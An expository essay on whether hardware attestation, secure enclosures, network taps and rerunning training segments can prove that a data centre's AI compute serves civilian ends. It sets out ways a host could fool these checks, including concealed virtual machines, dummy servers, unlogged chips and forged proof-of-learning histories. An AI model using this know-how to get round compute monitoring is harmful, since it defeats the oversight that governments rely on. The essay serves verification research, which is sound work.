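# Attesting AI Workloads: Can Hardware Certify That Computing Power Is Used for Civilian Ends?

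## What a certificate of civilian use would have to prove

In attestation of AI workloads, computer hardware produces signed evidence about itself and the jobs it runs, so that an outsider can check claims about the computing without relying on the owner's word. Engineers already use attestation to protect customers' data on rented machines. Researchers in AI governance have proposed using it, together with other kinds of monitoring, to check whether companies and states follow rules on AI development. Few of them have directly addressed whether the same evidence could show that computing power serves civilian rather than military ends.

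Suppose a state hosts a data centre with 10,000 AI chips. Its government says the site serves only civilian customers, such as banks, hospitals, a weather service and chatbot companies. A rival government suspects that part of the site trains targeting models for the army, and asks for proof. The host is willing to offer some, but it will not let foreigners read its companies' models, code or customer files. A civilian-use certificate would be a statement that the computing at this site served no military purpose, backed by evidence the rival can check.

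### Who would want one

The rival in this example wants reassurance, because two states that would both prefer to keep AI out of some military role may each hold back only if they can see the other doing the same. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start from the premise that some parties will see an advantage in breaking an agreement, so governments need ways to detect violations and cannot rely on goodwill. The paper is about limits on AI development, for instance in a treaty between the United States and China, rather than promises of civilian use. But its assumption that the party that might cheat is a state with money, engineers and control of its own territory also applies here. Evidence that would satisfy a company's auditor may be worth little against such an opponent.

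Exporters have a more immediate interest. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, largely sorts buyers by country. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The same rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned users (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop anyone from getting round the existing restrictions by renting chips in a third country. The remote-access requirement depends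 on where the customer has its headquarters, not on what it computes, so a Chinese hospital group and a Chinese arms maker count towards the same threshold.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that American export controls on more than a dozen countries affect benign uses of chips as well as the military uses that worry Washington. They suggest that if exporters could check how buyers use the chips, American firms could sell more of them and the government could still meet its security objectives.

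A paper version of such a certificate already exists. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 if the exporter certifies that several conditions are met. The sale must not breach any controls on end uses or end users, the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and six other jurisdictions. An independent American laboratory must also test the performance of sample chips before they ship. After delivery, BIS has to rely on the exporter's certification and whatever it can find out itself.

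G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has announced a framework that would give regulators continuous evidence of where its American chips are, who controls them and whether they are being used as authorised. It plans to track use down to the token, the fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. G42 did not explain how a record of tokens would show that a use was authorised.

There may be private demand as well. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, mention developers who want to prove that a model passed a safety test without handing over the model, and customers who want to know they are getting the model they pay for. They compare the AI market with the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers held back because sellers knew much more about a car's condition. The comparison also fits the limits of the idea, because an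 odometer records how far a car has been driven but not what it carried.

### The terms

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic AI uses, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Operators wire thousands of these chips into a cluster to work on one job together. Compute means computing power, or the number of operations a job uses. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, and the code that applies them. Training makes or changes the weights. The chips run the model on data, measure the error, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this a great many times. Inference uses the weights, without changing them, to turn an input, such as a question or a satellite image, into an output. A workload is any training or inference job.

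Attestation relies on a few cryptographic tools, including hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. This makes a hash useful as a commitment. The host can give a checker the hash of a training log today, keep the log secret, and reveal it next year. If anyone has altered a line in the meantime, the hashes will differ. For a digital signature, the signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. In attestation, the private key is stored inside the hardware, and the message describes the hardware's identity, state or activity.

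Neither a commitment nor a signature guarantees that a statement is true. Someone can commit to a false log, and a signature made with a stolen key still passes the check. In computer scientists' terms, the party that wants to show compliance is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. Here the prover is the host state and the verifier is its rival.

### The claims inside the certificate

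"This data centre serves only the economy" bundles several claims, and the evidence for one of them can be excellent while another has none.

The most tangible claim is that the site holds these 10,000 chips, at this address, and no others. It is false if some of the chips have gone elsewhere or if the site has more of them hidden. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the 2026 indictment of three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro for an alleged conspiracy to smuggle chips to China. According to the allegations, the scheme involved replacing the missing equipment with non-working dummy servers that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who only counted stickers would have certified a site filled with such servers. One defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's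 local law firm during the inspection.

A second claim gives the amount of work. Avellar and Grunewald use the standard estimate:

$$\text{operations} = \text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{active seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in use. With a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second, a utilisation of 40 per cent and 90 days of running, the 10,000 chips perform about $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The host falsifies the claim if it reports a lower utilisation or fewer hours than the true figures. Only this total shows how much work the site has done; the rate, in operations per second, gives the capacity available at a given moment. The American threshold for remote access is a rate, 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". The chips that became eligible for case-by-case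 review in January must stay below 21,000 units each, so reaching the threshold takes more than 570 of them.

A correct total does not show whether the work was training, inference, or something other than AI. A host could misreport the type of work by recording a training run as customer service. Outside measurements provide only limited help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. The distinction between training and inference may also be becoming less useful. Baker and colleagues point out that generating synthetic data, which is inference, may be a growing part of training, so a log full of inference can belong to a training project.

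The certificate would also have to prove that the declared code ran on the declared data and made or used the declared model. The host can commit to these files with hashes, but a hash only fixes what the files contain. If the host commits to a harmless model and loads a different one, or trains on undeclared data as well, the commitments stay valid even though the claim is false. The verifier also needs evidence that links the files to what the chips did.

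The certificate would also have to name the recipients of the outputs, or at least their type. A front company among the customers would make that claim false. Even an accurate customer list may prove little, because outputs are easy to copy. A logistics firm could buy a forecast and pass it to the defence ministry without involving any chip at the site.

The rival cares most about purpose, which is the hardest claim to tie to any record, even leaving aside the difficulty of defining military use. A model that plans delivery routes can perform the same operations whether the lorries carry insulin or ammunition. A claim of civilian use is false if somebody ran the job with military intent or used the results for military ends, so checking it requires knowing people's plans and later conduct. Avellar and Grunewald describe a check in which chip exporters compare a customer's declared use with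 its line of business. They rate its effectiveness "Low", which on their scale means that a moderately resourced adversary can defeat it alone.

Even if all of this is true of every job in the host's log, the log could still omit a job. The certificate must therefore also show that the log is complete and no other workload ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on showing that a cluster executed no undeclared workloads, and does not address which workloads a rule should allow. Cloud companies' records do not establish completeness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies this as their main limitation, because each provider's records cover only its own service and miss the chips that a company or a ministry runs on its own premises.

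### Four subgoals

Baker and colleagues organize most of these claims in a framework. They subdivide the distinction that the International Atomic Energy Agency makes at nuclear sites between checking that a state's declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. Under their framework, the prover declares its large clusters and what it does with them, down to weights, data and code. The technology used for this lets the verifier test the material without getting a copy of it.

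| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | How the host could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A Accurate declarations | Declared workloads ran as declared | It declares one model and runs another |
| 1.B Required properties | Declared models, data and code meet the rule | It openly declares a forbidden model and hopes that nobody notices |
| 2.A No undeclared use of known clusters | Declared workloads account for the clusters' use | It slips in an extra training run |
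| 2.B No hidden clusters | No large cluster exists outside the declarations | It keeps chips in a concealed hall or at a secret site |

If all four hold, every large use of AI compute complied with the rule. The scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a careful cheater will pick the subgoal where detection is least likely. If the verifier would catch a violation of 1.A, 1.B or 2.A nine times in ten, but a hidden cluster only three times in ten, a cheating host faces a risk of roughly 30 per cent of being caught. Baker and colleagues add that this rule of thumb does not account for a host who spreads small violations over several subgoals.

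A cap on how much computing power a state may own requires only subgoal 2.B, and a promise to run a particular job requires only 1.A. A civilian-use certificate covers everything the chips did, so under the framework, it requires all four subgoals. However, a certificate about one site could still be true if there were a hidden cluster in another province, though it would be of little use.

The framework from Baker and colleagues handles rules that someone can specify as measurable properties of models, data and code. They did not build it to establish purposes, although they do list military limits among the rules they have in mind. The claims about hardware, amount, kind and content fit into it fairly well. The claims about recipients and purpose fit only through 1.B, and only after somebody has translated "civilian" into such properties.

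### Large uses only

The framework also covers only large-scale AI development or deployment, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months. A few months of work on one model at the example site would qualify, but a three-week job on 200 of its chips would not.

They stop there partly to avoid intrusion. A hundred high-end gaming cards, which anyone can buy, have the computing power of 33 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, so a verifier policing tens of chips would have to be sure that nobody had quietly assembled a hundred gaming cards. Verification is also imprecise. It relies on random samples and approximate measurements, so small violations are hard to tell from noise. The 200-chip job takes about 100,000 chip-hours, less than half a per cent of the 21.6 million that the whole site has in 90 days.

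This limit is probably a bigger problem for a civilian-use certificate than for the rules that Baker and colleagues mainly considered, which concern the most capable models and therefore enormous clusters. Avellar and Grunewald observe that some of the most worrying end uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of compute. Any size threshold may also have to be low because, as Scher and Thiergart note, several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. A verifier who faces a determined state may therefore have to watch even relatively small data centres.

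### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, each of which, in its full form, could serve all four subgoals on its own. Security features inside the AI chips could sign certificates of the workloads they run. Network taps could record data that passes between machines. Analog sensors, such as power meters, could show how hard the chips worked, while trusted computers elsewhere rerun samples of the declared workloads. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which all depend on people. These layers also protect the technical ones, because a state that wants to forge its chips' signatures needs engineers, who could reveal the forgery.

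The layers that depend on people need little new technology and could start soonest, but it is unclear how reliable they would be against a small, loyal team. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could still be circumvented until research has progressed substantially. They think only the chip features and the network taps might cover small-scale uses of the most capable models. The chip features offer the most direct view of what a chip computes, but they are also the layer that requires the verifier to trust hardware in the prover's possession, possibly from a factory that the verifier does not trust either.

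## Attestation built into the chip

The program, weights and data of an AI job all pass through the chips that run it. If a chip could sign a record of them with a key that the chip's owner cannot access, the rival in the example would depend much less on outside measurement. Manufacturers have already built part of the technology this requires, mainly for cloud customers who do not want to trust the company that runs their servers.

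### From power-on to signed report

In remote attestation, a computer proves to someone elsewhere, the verifier, which software it started with. The manufacturer fuses a unique secret key into the chip. That key certifies an attestation key, which signs the reports, and a chain of certificates links both keys to the manufacturer's master key. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that without the certificates, a verifier knows only that some key signed the report.

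When the machine powers on, a small program in read-only memory loads the firmware, the low-level code that gets the memory and other devices running. The firmware loads the bootloader, the bootloader loads the core of the operating system (the kernel), and applications come last. In a measured boot, the machine hashes each layer and folds the result into a running value:

$$m_{\text{new}} = H(m_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{next layer}))$$

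Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. The final value depends on every layer and on their order, so a host that swaps the kernel cannot restore the expected value by loading an approved application afterwards. Measured boot only records what ran, whereas a related feature, secure boot, makes the chip refuse system software that lacks an approved signature.

The verifier now sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The machine puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs it. The nonce prevents the host from replaying an old report from when the machine was running approved software. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

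*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a worked example of a cloud customer using attestation to protect a machine-learning model. The model arrives in Microsoft's cloud encrypted. A virtual machine (a software-simulated computer that can share a physical machine with others) sends its attestation to a key service, which compares it with the customer's policy. The service releases the decryption key only if the values match, and it encrypts the key so that only that virtual machine can open it.

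The virtual machine in the example is a trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts or isolates its memory, so that in normal operation even an administrator with full rights over the server cannot read it. Vendors sell such environments, combined with attestation, as confidential computing.

### What a valid report leaves open

The NIST example runs on an Intel processor, not an AI chip. According to Gloria Z, Nvidia's H100 has its own identity and attestation key, and a protected component on the chip measures its firmware. The software that sets up the job runs in a virtual machine on the server's main processor, which produces a separate report. The virtual machine's start-up program can fetch the H100's report and bundle it with the main processor's, and an encrypted link protects the data that the processors exchange. The H100's report therefore mostly covers the chip's identity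 and firmware, and the verifier learns about the job from the main processor's report.

Baker and colleagues note that Huawei, Google and Graphcore have also built or announced versions of confidential computing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reviewed the technology in April 2025, when its reach across large clusters was limited. Nvidia's early-access version covered a single server at the time, and Nvidia did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

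If every machine at the example site returns a valid report, the rival learns that genuine hardware started an inference program with a particular hash. A general-purpose inference program has the same hash whether it loads a medical model or a targeting model. The designers can have the machine measure the weights too, so that the rival also learns which file the machine loaded, but the hash does not show what the model can do.

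Cloud customers hardly notice this gap, because they usually wrote the program and know what it does. A treaty verifier would compare hashes with a list that somebody has to compile by examining other people's software. Bartock and colleagues call something "trusted" if others rely on it and "trustworthy" if it deserves that reliance. A valid report identifies the program the rival is relying on, but somebody still has to read the code to judge whether it is trustworthy, and confirm that the program on the machine was built from that code. This confirmation is easy only if anyone can rebuild an identical program from the source, and Gloria Z notes that most software projects do not achieve this.

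The measurement may also omit something that matters, such as a setting that changes how the program behaves. The operator can then change the behaviour while the hash stays the same. The security firm Trail of Bits strongly emphasised this kind of gap in its audit of WhatsApp's design for private AI. Measurements made at launch can also become outdated, since a compromised kernel could replace programs later.

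A bigger gap is that an operator can start a second, unmonitored virtual machine on the same server as the attested one, and neither can see what the other is doing. Gloria Z works through a data centre that happens to match the example, with 10,000 chips that each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second. If 1 per cent of the capacity goes to concealed work, that work runs at $10^{17}$ operations per second and reaches a total of $10^{24}$ in about 100 days, and every report the verifier receives in that time could still be valid. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which ran the fellowship behind her analysis, uses that total as a strict threshold in its proposed treaty.

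### Signing a record of the job

The workload certificates proposed by Baker and colleagues would extend attestation from a machine's start-up to the jobs it runs. They rely on secure boot that the host cannot switch off or undermine without leaving traces. This would ensure that the AI chips and the processors that direct them always run system software that logs workloads and signs the results.

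When the host loads a job, it declares in a fixed format whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, training data and users' data. It does not need to declare the code separately, because the processors receive it anyway. The system software compares the declaration with the code and with the data moving through the chips. It can then sign a certificate that this code and data produced this model, or that this model produced this text from that input.

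Petrie and Aarne describe how one company, EQTY Lab, links the parts of such a record. Keys in the main processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software that the machine loads at the start, along with a temporary session key. The session key then signs any code or data that arrives later. An auditor who holds the full log can follow the signatures from the finished model back to the hardware.

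Checking that the labels are true is harder. A dishonest host could label a harmless file as the model while the chips use something else. The software also can't assume that the cluster's inputs are training data and its outputs are the trained model, since the host could encode forbidden weights in an innocent-looking output or generate training data inside the cluster. Baker and colleagues propose that the software look for behaviour that is hard to avoid. For example, chips regularly pool their results during training in an operation called all-reduce, which should involve the real weights. They list as unsolved the general problem of identifying the code, models and data even if the host tries to disguise them.

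The checks could run directly on the cluster or in a trusted execution environment, which would hide the host's files from the verifier and the verifier's tests from the host. Alternatively, the system software could just sign the log for later analysis.

A host might also delete a certificate that it wants to hide. To prevent this, the chips could store a counter that only goes up. If the counter stands at 500 and the verifier has 499 certificates, one is missing. Chips could also lose some of their functions until the verifier confirms it has received the latest certificates.

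When a job runs on thousands of chips, the record's reliability depends on which chips are in the cluster. Baker and colleagues consider a host that mixes compliant chips with others that keep no log. The others could exchange data with the compliant chips unrecorded, or a corrupted main processor could send a compliant chip unlogged instructions. So each chip would have to check proof from its neighbours that they run the same protocol, or the main processor would have to list every chip in the certificate to reveal additions and omissions. Encryption or repeated challenges would then confirm that the connected chip is still the one that gave the proof.

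Only limited versions of such certificates exist. One is Mithril Security's AICert, which traces how a model was made. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* warned in August 2025 that AICert was still under development and should not be used for AI systems in production.

If the certificates worked as intended, they would be good evidence for the claim about content. The rival could confirm that a bank's fraud-detection model was trained on the declared payment records, though someone would still have to decide which models and data count as civilian.

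### A separate processor inside a sealed box

AI chips are complicated, proprietary and built for speed, which makes it hard to trust their reports about their own workloads. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes FlexHEG, a design that adds a separate guarantee processor next to the AI chip, where it can read everything that goes in or out. This processor can be smaller and slower than the AI chip, and its makers can publish the whole design for others to audit.

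The guarantee processor would sign statements about the AI chip's work. Guarantee processors on many chips could combine their results into one claim, for instance that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number. Petrie and Aarne would also like the guarantee processor to check some of the AI chip's arithmetic by repeating it. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main processing units, so the guarantee processor would need roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power to keep up with one of them.

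A secure enclosure surrounds both processors and the memory. If sensors detect an attempt to open it, the device wipes its secrets, including the key it uses to sign its statements. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses on it. The tamper sensors would be independent of the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set off the mechanism remotely.

How strong the enclosure has to be depends on what the host has promised. According to Petrie and Aarne, an enclosure used to verify past use only needs to show marks when someone tampers with it. A host that wants to cheat secretly cannot let inspectors find a few hundred broken seals.

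A promise about future use needs more than detection, because the host may stop caring whether anyone notices. If war breaks out, the government in the example could openly cut the guarantee processors off its 10,000 chips and use the chips for military work. To prevent this, the device has to disable the AI chip before anyone can bypass the rules. This difference is important for a civilian-use certificate because a rival may worry less about what the site did last year than about what it could do in a crisis.

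FlexHEG can enforce rules as well as report on them. One rule that Petrie and colleagues suggest, which is closely related to certifying civilian use, would allow powerful models to run only on approved devices. A state could then show that its civilian models run only in known civilian data centres. This would keep copies of a model off an army's own servers, but an officer could still log in to a civilian service.

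Enforcement also gives somebody power over the host's economy. In the FlexHEG design, a device may stop working unless it installs an update every few months, and whoever approves the updates can change the rules. Petrie and colleagues would require several states to sign a change. Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which a few of the host's own chips issue operating licences while the verifier monitors their communications, so it sees every licence but cannot refuse one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes making the lock harder to break by placing thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which stops essential operations unless it finds an up-to-date authorisation. An attacker would have to get past all of them without damaging the chip.

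Nobody has shown an enclosure for AI chips that would stop a determined state. Tamper-responsive enclosures exist for the small processors that guard cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the top rating under the relevant US standard. They knew of no public break of these devices, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. The enclosures would have to be adapted to AI chips, which give off a lot of heat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that software updates could deliver some verification features on existing hardware, but lists tamper resistance against well-resourced attackers among the open problems.

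### Back doors and broken seals

All of this evidence depends on keys issued by a handful of companies. Gloria Z points out that anyone who controls a manufacturer's certifying keys can in principle produce a valid report for any software, even without the chip. She considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept.

Which side has reason to distrust the chips depends on where they come from. If the host bought American chips and the United States is the verifier, the United States may be fairly comfortable with the manufacturer's keys, while the host fears hidden surveillance or a remote off-switch. If the chips are the host's own, the verifier has to rely on a company that the host's government can pressure.

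An untrusted designer could also build in hidden functions or misstate a chip's performance, which would distort any estimate of how much work it has done. Firmware's measurements of itself are not conclusive either, because malicious firmware may hide its own changes. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the manufacturer's usual authority to approve firmware and having the host and verifier work out the expected measurements together. To check the hardware, laboratories could strip sampled chips layer by layer and compare electron-microscope images with the disclosed design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory can save time by working on different layers of several copies at once.

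Even honest manufacturers make mistakes. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and hardware trust technologies. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly bypassed leading companies' security features. Some products, such as iPhones, have become more secure through years of attacks and fixes. But chip makers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and a flaw in the hardware itself usually remains for the life of the chip.

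The example is also harder to defend against than the situation most of these products are made for. Locked cages and cameras help protect a cloud company from a rogue employee. In the example, the suspect owns the cages and cameras, and can practise attacks on identical chips for as long as it likes.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer several ways for rivals to trust the same device. The rivals could review an existing open-source design together, or develop a new one, with each side's engineers justifying every choice to the other. An open design may not be enough on its own, because subtle weaknesses can be hard to find. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting them in two published encryption standards, and weaknesses in physical defences would be even harder to spot.

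Rivals who cannot work together could each supply a guarantee processor. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs disagreed, so a back door in one would be of little use without a matching one in the other. The two sides would still need an enclosure they both trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one side's enclosure inside the other's, or having each side build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since each would want its rival's enclosures to be hard to open. In their illustration, redundancy raises the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent.

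A good design only helps if the factory follows it. Aarne and Petrie want representatives of each bloc at the factory, tamper-evident packaging for devices shipped between facilities, and random assignment of devices to test laboratories and customers, so that nobody can arrange to buy a compromised batch. They would also examine a small random sample, perhaps one device in 1,000, much more closely.

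### How much a sample can catch

Suppose that somebody slips $n$ altered chips into production, and that inspectors examine a random share $p$ of all chips. Each altered chip escapes inspection with probability $1-p$, so all of them escape with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 1/1000$ and $n = 1000$, this gives $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure, but they mislabel the expression in a footnote as the probability that inspectors sample none of the altered chips, which is $(1-p)^n$, or about 37 per cent.

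The chance of detection depends on the number of altered chips. At the same sampling rate, inspectors have only a 9.5 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100, and a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a single chip. These odds are reassuring if the concern is a large secret training run, which needs many chips. They are much less reassuring for a rule that models must not leave approved data centres, because, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, one compromised device may be enough to get a model out.

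Inspecting three chips in every 1,000 would raise the chance of catching the batch of 1,000 to 95 per cent. For an order of 10,000 chips, that means inspecting 30. If the inspection destroys them and each costs $30,000, the price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, the loss is $900,000 on a $300 million order. Catching a batch of 100 with the same probability would require inspecting about 3 per cent of the order, or 300 chips, at a cost of $9 million.

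The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise one only with probability $d$, the chance of detection falls to $1-(1-pd)^n$. At one altered chip in 1,000 and $d = 0.5$, it falls from 63 to 39 per cent. If the alteration is invisible to the microscope, $d$ is zero and a larger sample does not help.

### Chips already in use

Built-in protections don't cover chips already sold without them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start serious work. If they started in December 2026, the change would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

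Even this estimate is probably optimistic for civilian-use certificates. Older chips would matter for longer than it suggests, because a chip too old for training the best models may still be good for analysing drone footage. Aarne and Petrie propose registering AI chips that lack the mechanism and watching for secret stockpiles. Replacing the older chips early would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million H100s, about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

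Retrofitting existing chips could shorten the wait. Petrie and Aarne are particularly interested in the network card, which handles traffic between servers and is already replaced by some operators with their own. A modified card could act as the guarantee processor for existing chips, but an added part is easier to disconnect than one inside the chip, so the retrofit would need its own enclosure. Firmware updates would be quicker still, but they need the manufacturer's help and rely on whatever physical security the chip already has.

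### Whether rivals should try to share silicon

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from MIRI, recommends that the field give very low priority to the search for general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states could both trust. One reason is that a manufacturer can alter a chip without adding circuitry or changing the layout, so even an electron microscope may miss the alteration. Another is that researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades on electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

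Cankaya proposes that each side bring processors it trusts. Network taps would record evidence of what the cluster did, the two sides would separately recompute samples of the work, and the results would have to agree. People would still have to guard the site and check that the equipment is wired correctly, but they would not have to inspect the chips in depth.

Baker and colleagues are less pessimistic about inspection, and cite work suggesting that stripping and scanning selected parts of a chip may reveal even malicious analogue circuits. If so, $d$ in the sampling formula would be well above zero for such back doors, and oversight of production would be worth paying for. But $d$ may still be close to zero for alterations that add no circuitry. Gloria Z is hopeful because open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, already exist, some open designs have reached commercial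 products, and companies that sell private AI services have their own reasons to make hardware easier to audit. She concedes that these companies gain little from defending against a hostile state.

The two camps differ less than they seem to. The FlexHEG version with two guarantee processors also lets each side trust only its own component. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The camps still disagree, mostly about how much complicated hardware both sides have to trust and how soon a system must be ready. Cankaya wants one that could be ready in weeks or months, while the built-in version of FlexHEG would take years to displace older chips.

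Cankaya's argument seems stronger for the next few years, at least between hostile states. A verifier would be unwise to base a certificate on the signature of a chip that the host or its allies designed, made and guard. The signatures may still be worth collecting, since a host that forges them must also make them match every other record. The case for trusting the signatures is stronger between an exporter and a buyer with no chip industry of its own, because the exporter's side made the chip and the main remaining worry is that the buyer will tamper with it after delivery.

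## Checking declared workloads without trusting the chip

If the rival cannot rely on a signature from the host's chips, it can rerun some of the work on other machines and check whether the results match. Rerunning everything would take a second data centre as large as the first, but a small random sample can be almost as informative, provided the host must commit to its records before it learns which parts the rival will pick.

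### Repeating part of a training run

During training, the chips work through the data in batches, and operators regularly save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) so that they do not lose the whole run in a crash. Anyone who has one checkpoint, the data that came after it, the code and its settings can rerun the training up to the next checkpoint and compare the results.

Suppose the host declares that a bank used the site to train a fraud-detection model. The host hashes the data, the code, the settings and every checkpoint, and gives the hashes to the rival. The rival chooses segments of the training run at random only after it has the hashes. For each segment, the host loads the opening checkpoint, the code and the relevant data onto a trusted cluster, a set of machines whose results both sides accept. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, reruns the segment and reports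 whether the result matches the next committed checkpoint. The rival learns only whether there was a match, and the bank's payment records stay on the cluster.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) worked out the core of this scheme in *Proof-of-Learning* for a different purpose, which was to let a company prove that it had trained a model itself rather than stolen it. A thief who has only the finished weights lacks the training history, and the researchers hoped that faking a convincing one would take at least as much work as honest training.

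In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) turned the idea into a way for governments to check that large training runs follow the rules. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the owner for the training history that explains them. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody could collect enough unmonitored ones for a large run.

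The firmware links the history to what the chips did. Without it or a substitute, the host could present a flawless record of a run that took place elsewhere. But relying on firmware brings back the problems of trusting the host's chips, so later proposals moved the recording to devices outside those chips.

### Forged histories

Proof-of-learning turned out to be easier to forge than its inventors had hoped. Two runs of the same training segment rarely give exactly the same weights, so the verifier has to accept small differences. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) showed how to exploit this tolerance to forge training histories for finished models, using less computation than training them would take. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which several of the original inventors co-wrote,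 found further weaknesses and concluded that nobody could prove the scheme secure without a better theory of how training behaves.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addressed some of these weaknesses. In its protocol, the trainer commits in advance to the random seed that determines the model's starting weights, so a forger can't choose a convenient starting point later. The verifier also tests the checkpoints. A model briefly fits the data it has just processed better than other data, so each checkpoint should show this better fit on the batches that the record lists immediately before it. These tests caught all the attacks then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

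A statistical trace is harder to find if the host adds only a little undeclared data. This gap may be acceptable for a treaty on the size of training runs, which was Shavit's main concern. It is more worrying for a civilian-use certificate, because a few thousand labelled military images may be enough to adapt a general image model, and they would be a tiny fraction of the run's data.

### How many segments to check

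As with the altered chips, the chance of finding at least one false segment is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is now the share of segments that are false and $n$ is the number that the verifier checks at random. If $p = 0.01$, the chance is 63 per cent with 100 checks, about 95 per cent with 300, and 99.996 per cent with 1,000. These figures are almost the same whether the run has 10,000 segments or 10 million. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, 300 checks find one just 26 per cent of the time, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95 per cent.

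The computing needed to rerun segments depends on their length. If the host divides a 90-day training run on all 10,000 chips at the example site into 10,000 segments, each covers 13 minutes, or 2,160 chip-hours. Rerunning 300 of them takes 648,000 chip-hours, 3 per cent of the original run. Segments a tenth as long would reduce this to 0.3 per cent, but the host would need ten times as many checkpoints. For the largest models, a checkpoint can take up 10 to 20 terabytes, including the working values needed to resume training. Storing 100,000 of them would take at least an exabyte, or a million terabytes. The bank's fraud model would be much smaller, so storage would hardly matter.

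Random checks are good at catching widespread cheating, but the host may not need to cheat widely. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 random checks will miss it 97 per cent of the time, and one false segment could be enough to splice an honest-looking beginning onto a model the host trained another way. Jia and colleagues therefore had the verifier check the segments with the largest changes in the weights, because a crude splice makes the weights change abruptly.

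### Following one request past the taps

A chatbot company at the site may answer millions of requests a day and have no long training history to replay. Cankaya's low-trust architecture, which uses network taps and has each side recompute results separately, suits this kind of work better.

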